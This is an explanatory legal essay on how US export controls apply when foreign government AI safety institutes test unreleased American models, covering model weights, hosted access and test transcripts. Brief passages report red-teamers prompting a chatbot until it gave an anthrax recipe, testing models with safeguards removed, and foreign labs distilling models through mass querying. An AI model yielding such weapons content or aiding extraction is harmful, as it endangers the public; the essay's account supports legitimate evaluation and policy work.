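# US export controls and foreign governments' access to unreleased AI models and evaluation data

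## Foreign government testing and the basics of US export law

US export controls are the federal rules on sending goods, software and technical information out of the United States, and on sharing some of that information with foreign nationals inside the country. Makers of machine tools, chips and encryption software have worked under these rules for decades. Since 2023, the rules have also mattered to a small group of public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Several of these bodies belong to foreign governments, and most of the models they want to see are unreleased and made by American companies.

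### Who tests models, and why

Developers test their own models and see more of them than any outsider does. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) accept this but argue that speed and commercial pressure can leave a developer with blind spots. They wrote their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, with Google's support. An outside evaluator can check the developer's results and try methods the developer did not use. If the evaluator finds a dangerous ability before release, the developer can still fix the model or hold it back.

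Governments have a security motive as well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It works with developers and with Britain's national security agencies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which the institute's testers sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. In spring 2026 the institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

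UK AISI was founded in November 2023 and has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. It cannot compel companies to hand over models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on developers' goodwill. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the institute its Mythos model, which the company was withholding from the public because of the model's hacking ability. No other government body outside the United States received Mythos for safety testing. But in September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing a report in the Telegraph, attributes this to a change of position by the Trump administration.

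The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, the same department that runs the export controls described below. CAISI's 2026 budget is about $10 million, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI has examined what models can do without their safeguards.

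Both institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* committed them to technical alignment on research, testing and guidance. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that in December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The network had the same ten members in July 2026, when it completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China and India have formed their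 own institutes but are not members.

### What a foreign evaluator may handle

"Access to a model" can mean very different things. Hurel and colleagues sort it into black-box access (the evaluator sees only what goes in and what comes out), grey-box access (a partial view of the inside) and white-box access (everything). They wrote their scheme for private evaluators and left government bodies aside, but the materials are much the same. Roughly from least to most sensitive, they are:

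1. Answers from a hosted model. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends it prompts over the internet and reads the replies, including the refusals.
2. A version with its safeguards off. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is able to do, whatever it would normally agree to do, needs a version without these protections. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models commits the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators such versions where appropriate.
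3. Internal documents. These run from a basic description of the model to its training methods, the reasons for its design and the layout of the developer's security.
4. Detailed test results. A score says little about how a model got there, so evaluators also want transcripts, the step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did. The transcript of a successful cyber test may contain a working attack.
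5. The weights. These are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, let anyone with enough computing power run the model. An evaluator who holds them can study the model's internal workings and retrain it, and the developer cannot be sure of ever getting a copy back.

The order is not fixed, because a transcript showing a new way into a bank's network could do more harm than many design documents. Evaluators ask for the lower items on the list because a model's replies alone can mislead. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Stephen Casper and others, who argue that black-box tests may misidentify why a model behaves as it does. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, so even this well-connected institute works without part of the third item.

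### The statute, the regulations and the control list

US export law starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes the President to regulate exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy and assigns most of the work to the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the office that audits the government for Congress, sets out this chain of authority.

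The core of the EAR is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Its first digit gives the broad category, and its letter gives the type of item. For example, ECCN 4E091 covered closed model weights from January 2025 until BIS removed the entry in November 2026. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry gets the label EAR99.

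With some exclusions, everything in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world is "subject to the EAR". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, this status does not by itself create a duty to get a license, so that duty must come from another rule.

Most of these further rules are list-based. The exporter finds the item's ECCN, looks up the reasons for controlling it and checks whether those reasons apply to the destination country. The same item may therefore need a license for one country but not for another.

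Other rules depend on who the recipient is or how they will use an item, and these can apply even to an EAR99 item that would otherwise need no license. They cover, among other things, nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, certain military-intelligence users, and parties on BIS's Entity List. Some also restrict what Americans anywhere in the world may do to support such work. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

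A license is permission from BIS for a particular export or set of exports. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations, so an exporter who meets its conditions does not need to apply for a license. The conditions can depend on the recipient. For the exceptions that cover encryption and cybersecurity items, for instance, the EAR classify foreign science and technology agencies as "more sensitive" government users, in the same group as armed forces and intelligence services. That description seems to fit a directorate of Britain's science department, though the effect of that classification depends on the exception and the country.

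Commerce investigates and enforces both civil and criminal violations. For a willful violation, ECRA allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, which Commerce adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also issue a denial order, which cuts a person or company off from exports under the EAR and could well matter more to a large developer than the fines.

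Two related sets of export controls are separate from the EAR. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control weapons, military services and related technical data. The Energy Department's Part 810 rules control technology for producing special nuclear material, which can fuel a bomb.

### The terms that decide a case

An *export* is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Emailing a controlled file to London is an export, as is shipping a crate there.

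A *reexport* occurs when someone sends an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If a British body passed such a file on to a partner institute in Tokyo, US law would still apply. Handing the file to a new user inside Britain is called an *in-country transfer* and can need permission too.

A *foreign person* is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers organizations not formed under US law, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expressly includes foreign governments and their agencies. UK AISI is therefore a foreign person, even though the UK is a US ally.

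In the EAR, *technology* has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for a few related activities such as installing or repairing it. The information may take any form, from a blueprint to a conversation. Information that does not meet this definition is outside the EAR, with one exception for boycott rules.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a *deemed export*. The law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. A separate legal test determines what counts as a "release".

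Published information falls outside the EAR. Technology and software count as published once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website, in a library or at a conference anyone may attend. A paper submitted to a journal also qualifies if the author intends it to become public. Fundamental research is excluded too, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A few items, such as some encryption software, remain controlled even after publication. UK AISI publishes some of its findings but shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies, and developers seldom publish raw test transcripts, so these exclusions do not cover much of the material that evaluators most want.

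### The London case

Suppose that an evaluator at a British government institute in London writes to a developer in California. The evaluator asks for a model that the developer has not yet released, and for the transcripts of the developer's own cyber tests on it. The developer could meet the first request by opening an account on its servers or by sending a copy of the weights. The transcripts would go as files. Before agreeing, the developer's lawyers would have to work through these questions:

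1. Is each thing on the list an item under the EAR at all? The weights, the model's answers and the transcripts may each be technology, software or neither, and the developer may already have published part of what they contain.
2. Does an export take place? If the weights stay in California and only answers cross the Atlantic, the lawyers must decide what, if anything, has left the United States.
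3. Which ECCN covers the item, or is it EAR99?
4. Does that classification require a license for the United Kingdom? If it does not, does a rule on end use or end users, or a letter from BIS to this developer?
5. Who in London will see the material? An American leads UK AISI's red team, the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses, and a colleague at the next desk may hold the passport of a third country.
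6. If a license is necessary, does an exception cover a foreign government body?
7. Where may the material go next? The institute may want to show a transcript to a British intelligence agency or to another member of the network.
8. Does any of it belong under ITAR or Part 810 instead?

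## Controls on the model weights themselves

A developer deciding whether to send a copy of its weights to London has to find the right entry on the Commerce Control List. From January 2025 to November 2026, the list had an entry specifically for model weights, ECCN 4E091. BIS created it as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, but never enforced it. Its details still show how the US government would have treated foreign evaluators under a general control on weights.

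### What BIS set out to control

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule concerned advanced chips. BIS added controls on model weights because it expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to build weapons or mount cyberattacks. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove a developer's safeguards. A model's architecture and code are often public or open to reverse engineering, whereas producing the weights takes months of work on thousands of chips. The weights are also a file, which can be copied any number of times once it leaks. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion even when a vetted recipient in an allied country held the weights.

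The rule required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country. It placed no new restriction on hosted access.

The entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any value learned during training, such as network weights and biases. The entry did not cover test transcripts, design documents or training code. It also did not cover an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) if the training up to that point had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

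### Working the threshold

BIS used training compute, the number of mathematical operations used in training, as a stand-in for a model's ability, while acknowledging that better measures might emerge. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little.

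The notes to the entry show how to count. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a piece of data passes forward, which makes two operations. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust the parameters, takes four more. For a model with N parameters and D pieces of training data, the total is therefore:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

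For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model exceeds the threshold. If trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would use 9 × 10^25 operations and fall just short. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, N should be the number in use, since only operations actually performed count under the note. Developers seldom publish these figures for their leading models, so outsiders can usually only estimate which ones would have qualified.

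Fine-tuning and other later training also counted toward the total and could push a model over the licensing threshold. In some cases, so could the operations used to produce synthetic data, meaning training data generated by another model. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too. Suppose the model with 9 × 10^25 operations had used enough unpublished output from an older closed model to trigger this rule, and the older model had been trained with 5 × 10^25. The total would be at least 1.4 × 10^26, and the new model would need a license.

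The rule's preamble, where BIS explains its reasons, and its control list entry do not fully match. In the preamble, BIS at one point wrote "more than" 10^26 operations, but the entry has "10^26 or more". They also differ on how far a company could retrain an open model before the result became controlled, as described below. The entry's figures are the ones to use because it is the part with legal force.

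### Open models and weaker closed ones

Published weights were exempt, as published information generally is under the EAR. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now. It cited, among other benefits, that governments and independent researchers could examine these models for dangers.

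A company could also take a published model, train it further and keep the result private without falling under the control, if the extra training was small enough. The entry set the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The preamble has 2 × 10^25.)

The exemption applied only to weights that had already been published. If a developer planned to release a large enough model openly in June but sent the weights to a foreign institute for testing in May, those weights would still have been controlled when they were sent.

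BIS also exempted some closed models. The preamble described these as models less powerful than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. The entry itself instead exempted closed models trained with fewer than a certain number of operations. That number was how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open model on a set of widely used benchmarks. If it were 2 × 10^26, for example, the model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the calculation above would no longer need a license. BIS added that the number should not fall when training methods improved, so the effective threshold could rise as open models got better but would not fall again.

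This test measures training compute, which is a poor guide to capability when companies have secret methods. BIS noted that closed developers had proprietary techniques that produced more capability from the same compute. A company with good enough techniques could have trained a closed model that outperformed every open one and still been exempt. An inefficient developer could also have needed a license for a mediocre model.

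A developer could classify a model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. If there were no such opinions, the developer could ask BIS for a ruling.

### Weights made abroad with American chips

US export law sometimes applies to goods that have never been in the United States, because they were made with American technology. BIS applies it this way through foreign direct product rules, and it wrote a new one for model weights. If a developer outside the United States trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights also became subject to the EAR, regardless of their destination. Further training on other hardware did not remove that status.

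Almost every large developer uses these chips. A British company that trained a large closed model in Britain and gave a copy to UK AISI would have been making an in-country transfer under American law. The transfer would have qualified for a license exception, subject to the conditions below, but the company would have needed to know that the exception existed.

### Who could receive weights without a license

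BIS created a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) and described it in the preamble as the only one available for 4E091. It allowed organizations headquartered in any of 19 places to receive weights without a license: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU members (Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). These organizations could also keep the weights in a third country, except Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

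The text of License Exception AIA mentions neither foreign governments nor safety testing. It uses terms suited to businesses, referring to "entities" and to where their "ultimate parent company" has its headquarters. Still, there is a good argument that it covered government bodies. In the same rule, BIS limited an exception for chip manufacturing to private-sector users and expressly excluded anyone acting for a non-US government, but it put no such limit in AIA. A British agency would probably have qualified as an entity in a listed country, though BIS offered no exception designed for foreign governments.

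The main condition concerned storage. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial but readable copy, required the recipient to keep the weights in a facility that met detailed American security standards. These applied from January 2026 and included:

- security controls at the highest level that the US government sets for its own cloud suppliers, with an annual check by an assessor that the US program had accredited;
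- no windows in the server rooms, and either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
- storage on devices that held no other organization's data;
- vetting of anyone with unescorted access, which ruled out former employees of the Chinese government or military;
- limits on how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights.

The last of these could have caused particular trouble for evaluators. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the recipient had to restrict it to a narrow interface, for example one that only ran or fine-tuned the model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often want to read large amounts of data directly from it, but they might have been limited to such an interface even if the weights were stored in their own building.

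A developer needed a license outside the listed places, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial. The preamble is inconsistent about applications for recipients in the listed places. BIS wrote in one passage that it would presume denial for every application involving advanced weights, and a page later that it would presume approval for the listed places. The regulatory text sets a presumption of denial only for recipients headquartered outside those places.

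BIS also excluded deemed exports of weights, and the equivalent releases abroad, from the license requirement if the recipient worked for an organization headquartered in a listed place. In the preamble, this exclusion covers "persons employed" by such organizations, but the regulation itself covers only "permanent regular employees". A visiting academic or someone on a short secondment might not have qualified.

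The employee's nationality did not affect this exemption, so an Indian citizen on UK AISI's permanent staff could have worked with the weights on the same terms as a British colleague. The exemption did not extend to the entry's separate anti-terrorism control, which covered Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an Iranian colleague's case would have needed further analysis.

### Britain, Singapore, Kenya and the EU

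The table applies these rules to four evaluators, assuming a closed model above the threshold and a BIS that was enforcing the rule.

| Evaluator | Copy of the weights sent to its offices | Weights released to its staff in California |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No license, if storage met the standards | No license for permanent regular employees |
| Singapore's institute | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed |
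| Kenya's government evaluators | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed |
| EU AI Office | Probably no license, if storage met the standards | Probably no license for permanent regular employees |

Britain's case is the simplest. The main obstacles for UK AISI would have been the cost of a suitable facility and whether the developer was willing to hand over the weights. The institute could not have passed a copy to its Singaporean partners, because that would have been a reexport to an organization outside the listed places.

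BIS treated Singapore and Kenya, both founding members of the international network of institutes, like any other unlisted country. Seven of the ten founding members were countries on the list, so the rule would have split the network whenever joint work required the weights.

It is less clear whether the exception covered the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The list includes only 10 of the EU's 27 member states and not the EU itself. But the Commission has its headquarters in Brussels, and Belgium is listed, so on a plain reading the AI Office qualified. It could have stored weights in Luxembourg, which is not listed, because the exception depended on where the organization was based. However, the text was written with companies in mind, and a developer might well have asked BIS before relying on it for a body that belongs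 to 27 states. Sharing the weights with a national authority in Poland would have required a license either way.

### From announcement to removal

The AI Diffusion Rule remained law for 18 months after the Commerce Department stopped treating it as in force in May 2025. Lawyers and journalists often give that earlier date as the rule's end.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the storage standards. On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Commerce called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

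The confusion started with the announcement, which Commerce published in two versions, as GAO later pointed out. The web page said that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF, dated a day earlier, said that it had "initiated" one. Law firms repeated the stronger claim. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports only an instruction not to enforce the rule, despite its title. Repealing a regulation requires another regulation, which Commerce had not written.

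BIS did send a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The government's regulatory agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the 2025 rule and put a more streamlined framework in its place. The same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March.

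In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce's announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect. Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had begun the rescission process but had taken no final action, and confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

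GAO decided the case on 12 May 2026 and considered the two parts of the announcement separately. Congress had nothing to review yet in the rescission, which was only planned. The non-enforcement policy, however, applied to everyone covered by the rule, was definite, and needed no further step to complete it, so GAO concluded that the policy was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO answered that the policy had in practice suspended the license requirements for chips and weights.

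Although the decision did not revive the control, a developer that sent controlled weights to Singapore in March 2026, for example, was still breaking a regulation. The regulator had promised not to enforce it, but an administration can withdraw such a promise. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance. A cautious legal department could reasonably have treated the entry as a reason to refuse an institute in Singapore or Kenya, but hardly one in Britain.

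On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that the rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions and ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. The removal took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74970). Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) fairly describes this step as formalizing the rescission.

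Commerce had given its general reasons in May 2025, saying that it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI, and it told GAO that it had acted to protect industry from the rule's harmful effects. These objections apply to the rule as a whole, most of which was about chips, and do not explain why weights in particular should go uncontrolled. In its press release for the November rule, BIS (2026) does not mention weights either. It presents the measure as a way to close a gap in the chip controls and credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

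### What still applies to weights

Closed weights remain subject to the EAR if they are in the United States or of US origin, but the entry that named them is gone. Unless another entry describes a particular model, its weights are most naturally classified as EAR99. A developer can ordinarily send EAR99 items to Britain, Singapore or Kenya without a license, and the American storage standards no longer apply. The change matters most to evaluators in countries that were not on the list of 19.

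Such weights are still subject to the rules on recipients, uses and embargoed countries, and to BIS's power to restrict a single company by letter. BIS used that power in June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations.

Removing entry 4E091 also reopened an old question about whether model weights are technology or software. BIS had classed them as technology by giving the entry the letter E, although it described AI models in the same rule as "software programs". The distinction affects foreign staff in the United States because the deemed export rule does not cover compiled software. A file of learned numbers does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The classification will seldom matter as long as the weights are EAR99, but it would matter again under any new control.

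Weights trained abroad are now largely outside American jurisdiction. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items described in 4E091, so without that entry it covers nothing. The British company in the earlier example could give its model to UK AISI without considering American law, unless the model contained other controlled American material.

Evaluators need hardware to run a model's weights, and the November rule made that hardware harder for Singapore's institute to get. The rule added license requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would divert them. Its exclusion for qualifying recipients headquartered in the US does not cover a Singaporean public body. Singapore's evaluators can now receive a model's weights more easily than the newest chips to run them on. BIS is taking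 comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China moved toward controlling model weights in October 2026, a month before the United States stopped doing so. China's Announcement No. 48 contains draft thresholds for model weights and a registration duty that is already in force. The thresholds restrict nobody while they remain a draft, but a foreign institute that hopes to receive the weights of an unreleased Chinese model has reason to settle the terms early and to ask the developer whether the registration duty affects the transfer.

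Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, which foreign evaluators can download and test without needing permission. A later control could stop new releases, but it could not recall the copies that institutes already hold.

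## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Foreign evaluators mostly test American models through hosted access, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. If hosted access does not count as exporting the model, a license requirement for exporting the model does not apply to this testing.

Most closed weights are EAR99, so a British institute would ordinarily need no license, whether or not using a hosted model counts as an export. But in June 2026 Commerce sent a letter imposing a license requirement on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for every user. Such a requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers of the item, so its scope depends on what those terms mean.

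### The text on export and release

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines both ordinary exports, which leave the country, and deemed exports, which are made by "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The deemed export rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not the object code compiled from it.

Lawyers therefore ask what has left the United States when the evaluator is in London, and what the developer has released or transferred when the evaluator is visiting its office in California.

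Under Section 734.15, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" it, or receives it in an oral or written exchange. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted this wording, it explained that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release the technology for making it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the rule to require that inspection "actually" reveal technology, but the bureau thought this was already clear. That year, the State Department took the same position on potential access under ITAR, which Law360 (2016) describes as a significant change in a long-standing view.

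A separate rule, section 734.19, covers passwords and keys. Suppose a developer keeps encrypted weights on a server and sends an evaluator the decryption key. Sending the key requires a license if sending the weights would and the developer knows that an unlicensed release will result. For this purpose, unlike under the deemed export rule, a release of software includes object code. The person who uses the key to obtain the files is also responsible, even without knowing that they are controlled. BIS wanted to make clear that someone who breaks into a database, rather than the victim, has caused the release.

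An API key, the code that identifies a customer to a hosted model, lets the customer use the model but not open its files, so it is probably not "access information" as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the term. BIS later added a paragraph to section 734.19 on software keys, which it describes as allowing people to use software or hardware. That description fits an API key more closely, and a government lawyer could try to apply the paragraph to one. But customers of cloud services have always needed some way to log in, and BIS has said for years that using software in the cloud does not export it.

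### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security answers companies' questions in advisory opinions. In its first opinion on cloud computing, it concluded that companies renting out computing capacity over the internet provide a service outside the EAR, because they ship no commodity, software or technology to the user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). These companies therefore have no duty under the EAR to ask about a customer's nationality.

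BIS attached two conditions that matter to evaluators. First, a provider may be exporting technology if it sends the customer non-public manuals or gives technical help on how to use the system. Sending a private guide to a developer's testing interface could therefore count as an export, even if the testing itself does not. Second, Americans need a license to provide any service that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. This rule would apply to a hosted model used for such work, but testing whether a model could help a terrorist is not weapons work.

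The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the case of a hosted model. It concerned online stores whose customers use a program on the provider's server instead of downloading it. BIS found no export of software, since the foreign user only sends in data and receives processed data. The request also covered foreign governments that wanted to use restricted encryption software remotely. BIS saw no basis for requiring a license if the software was on a server in the United States, but added without explanation that "there may be export of technology in this context".

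A January 2011 opinion dealt with foreign administrators of cloud systems. Burns (2011), on Export Law Blog, pointed out that the problem extends to the whole internet, because foreign administrators of any server along the route might read controlled data. The same blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* welcomes the 2014 opinion but warns that Treasury sanctions can still prohibit providing the service, for example to a user in Iran.

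These opinions have limits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) notes that BIS tied its answer to the facts in the request and spoke only for itself. In the 2009 case, customers ran their own work and the provider could not see what it was, whereas an AI developer supplies the program and can usually read the prompts and answers. The 2014 opinion does cover a provider's own program, but the programs BIS had in mind processed the user's data, while a model can also give users information they never had.

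### The argument that hosted access is not an export

The *Harvard Law Review* essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, about the June order, gives the fullest version of this argument. The argument can be divided into six steps, some stronger than others.

1. The EAR control items and not services as such. BIS confirmed this in 2016, with narrow exceptions for weapons-related work and for servicing items involved in a violation.
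2. An export happens when an item leaves the country, or when technology or source code passes to a foreign person inside it. Harvard Law Review treats a release as the only route to a deemed export. The regulation is slightly wider because of the words "otherwise transferring", which BIS kept in 2016 even though a commenter found them confusing. But the thing transferred must still be technology or source code.
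3. In hosted use, the model stays where it is. Nobody disputes this. As Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, puts it, what crosses the border is access to a capability and not possession of the technology.
4. The answers do not reveal the weights, the architecture or the source code. This is true of ordinary chat, though not of every kind of access that evaluators ask for.
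5. A user who might be able to work backwards from the answers to the model has only potential access. This step relies on BIS's explanation of its rule. The wording of the rule itself is less explicit, so BIS could change its reading without amending the text, although that would invite a legal challenge.
6. The answers are not themselves controlled technology. This depends on what they contain, and it is the weakest step.

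The argument is convincing when applied to most users asking ordinary questions. Commerce evidently took a different view in June, but it has not published an explanation of how using a hosted model releases the model.

The Harvard Law Review also suggests that a widely available model might count as published and so fall outside the EAR. This argument is less persuasive because customers could use Fable 5 but could not get a copy of it. It also would not help an evaluator who wants to test a model before its release.

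### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will argue that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to release. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models by systematically questioning them. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that fear of distillation by a China-linked group helped prompt the June order, but Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

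This argument has some merit. The government cares about what a model can do, and a good enough imitation may be as dangerous as the original. The definition of release covers "visual or other inspection", which might include asking a model a million carefully chosen questions.

However, distillation does not give anyone the original model's weights, code or training methods. The imitator trains a different network with its own weights. BIS considered a related point in 2016, when its draft definition of technology referred to information "gleaned" by looking at an item. A commenter objected that what people can glean depends on how capable they are, which an exporter cannot know, and BIS changed the word to "revealed". A test based on how well a user could distill a model would have the same problem.

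Harvard Law Review relies on a comparison with object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet giving that program to a foreign colleague in California is not a deemed export. The comparison is useful but limited, because BIS expressly excluded object code from deemed exports, and sending the same program to London would still be an export. The exclusion shows only that BIS has accepted some risk of reverse engineering inside the United States.

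The AI Diffusion Rule may be better evidence. Its provisions on synthetic data show that BIS knew developers trained models on other models' output, but BIS placed no new restriction on hosted access to the models that produced that output.

Congress has also been considering other remedies. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, help companies counter these attacks.

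The risk of distillation is an especially weak reason to treat an allied government's tests as exports. Although an institute that sends thousands of automated prompts collects answers that someone could train a model on, the developer knows who the institute is, can limit the number of queries and can forbid training on the answers by contract.

### Answers as controlled technology

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to the running model. He doubts that access is an export, but suggests that some outputs may be. If a model explains how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, the explanation arguably meets the EAR's definition of technology, and it has clearly been released because the user has received it.

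Harvard Law Review replies that the June letter named two models but did not identify any outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help develop. It adds that users have, at most, potential access to answers a model has not yet generated.

Both are right, but about different things. If an engineer would need a license to email certain instructions to London, the developer would presumably need one for its model to send them. BIS's unexplained caveat in 2014 about exports of technology fits this reading. But the control would apply only to the answer containing those instructions and would not make every other conversation with the model an export. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign access needs a further justification, namely that the developer's safeguards cannot reliably stop the dangerous answers.

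This causes more trouble for evaluators than for ordinary customers, because evaluators deliberately seek dangerous answers. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a developer that switches off a model's safeguards for a weapons test would struggle to argue that it did not know the model would give such answers.

The developer might argue that the evaluator is the exporter, citing BIS's 2009 opinion that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer sends the results of its computing abroad. But those customers ran their own work, whereas here the developer's model writes the answer and the developer's server sends it. Whether an answer is controlled depends on its subject and on how much of it is already public.

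### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a bill on this gap in the law five months before the Anthropic order. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Mike Lawler introduced, passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The debate in the Congressional Record (2026) was mostly about chips. China cannot buy the most advanced American chips but can rent time on them in data centers elsewhere. Lawler called this a "major loophole" and said controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access. Representative Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. Some speakers used broader terms. Representative Bill Huizenga, for example, spoke of restricting China's cloud-based access to advanced AI technologies.

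Rozenshtein infers that the House acted because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software over the internet. The inference is reasonable and counts against interpreting the existing rules to cover hosted access. It is not conclusive, because one chamber's opinion of an older statute does not bind a court and the members were thinking of hardware.

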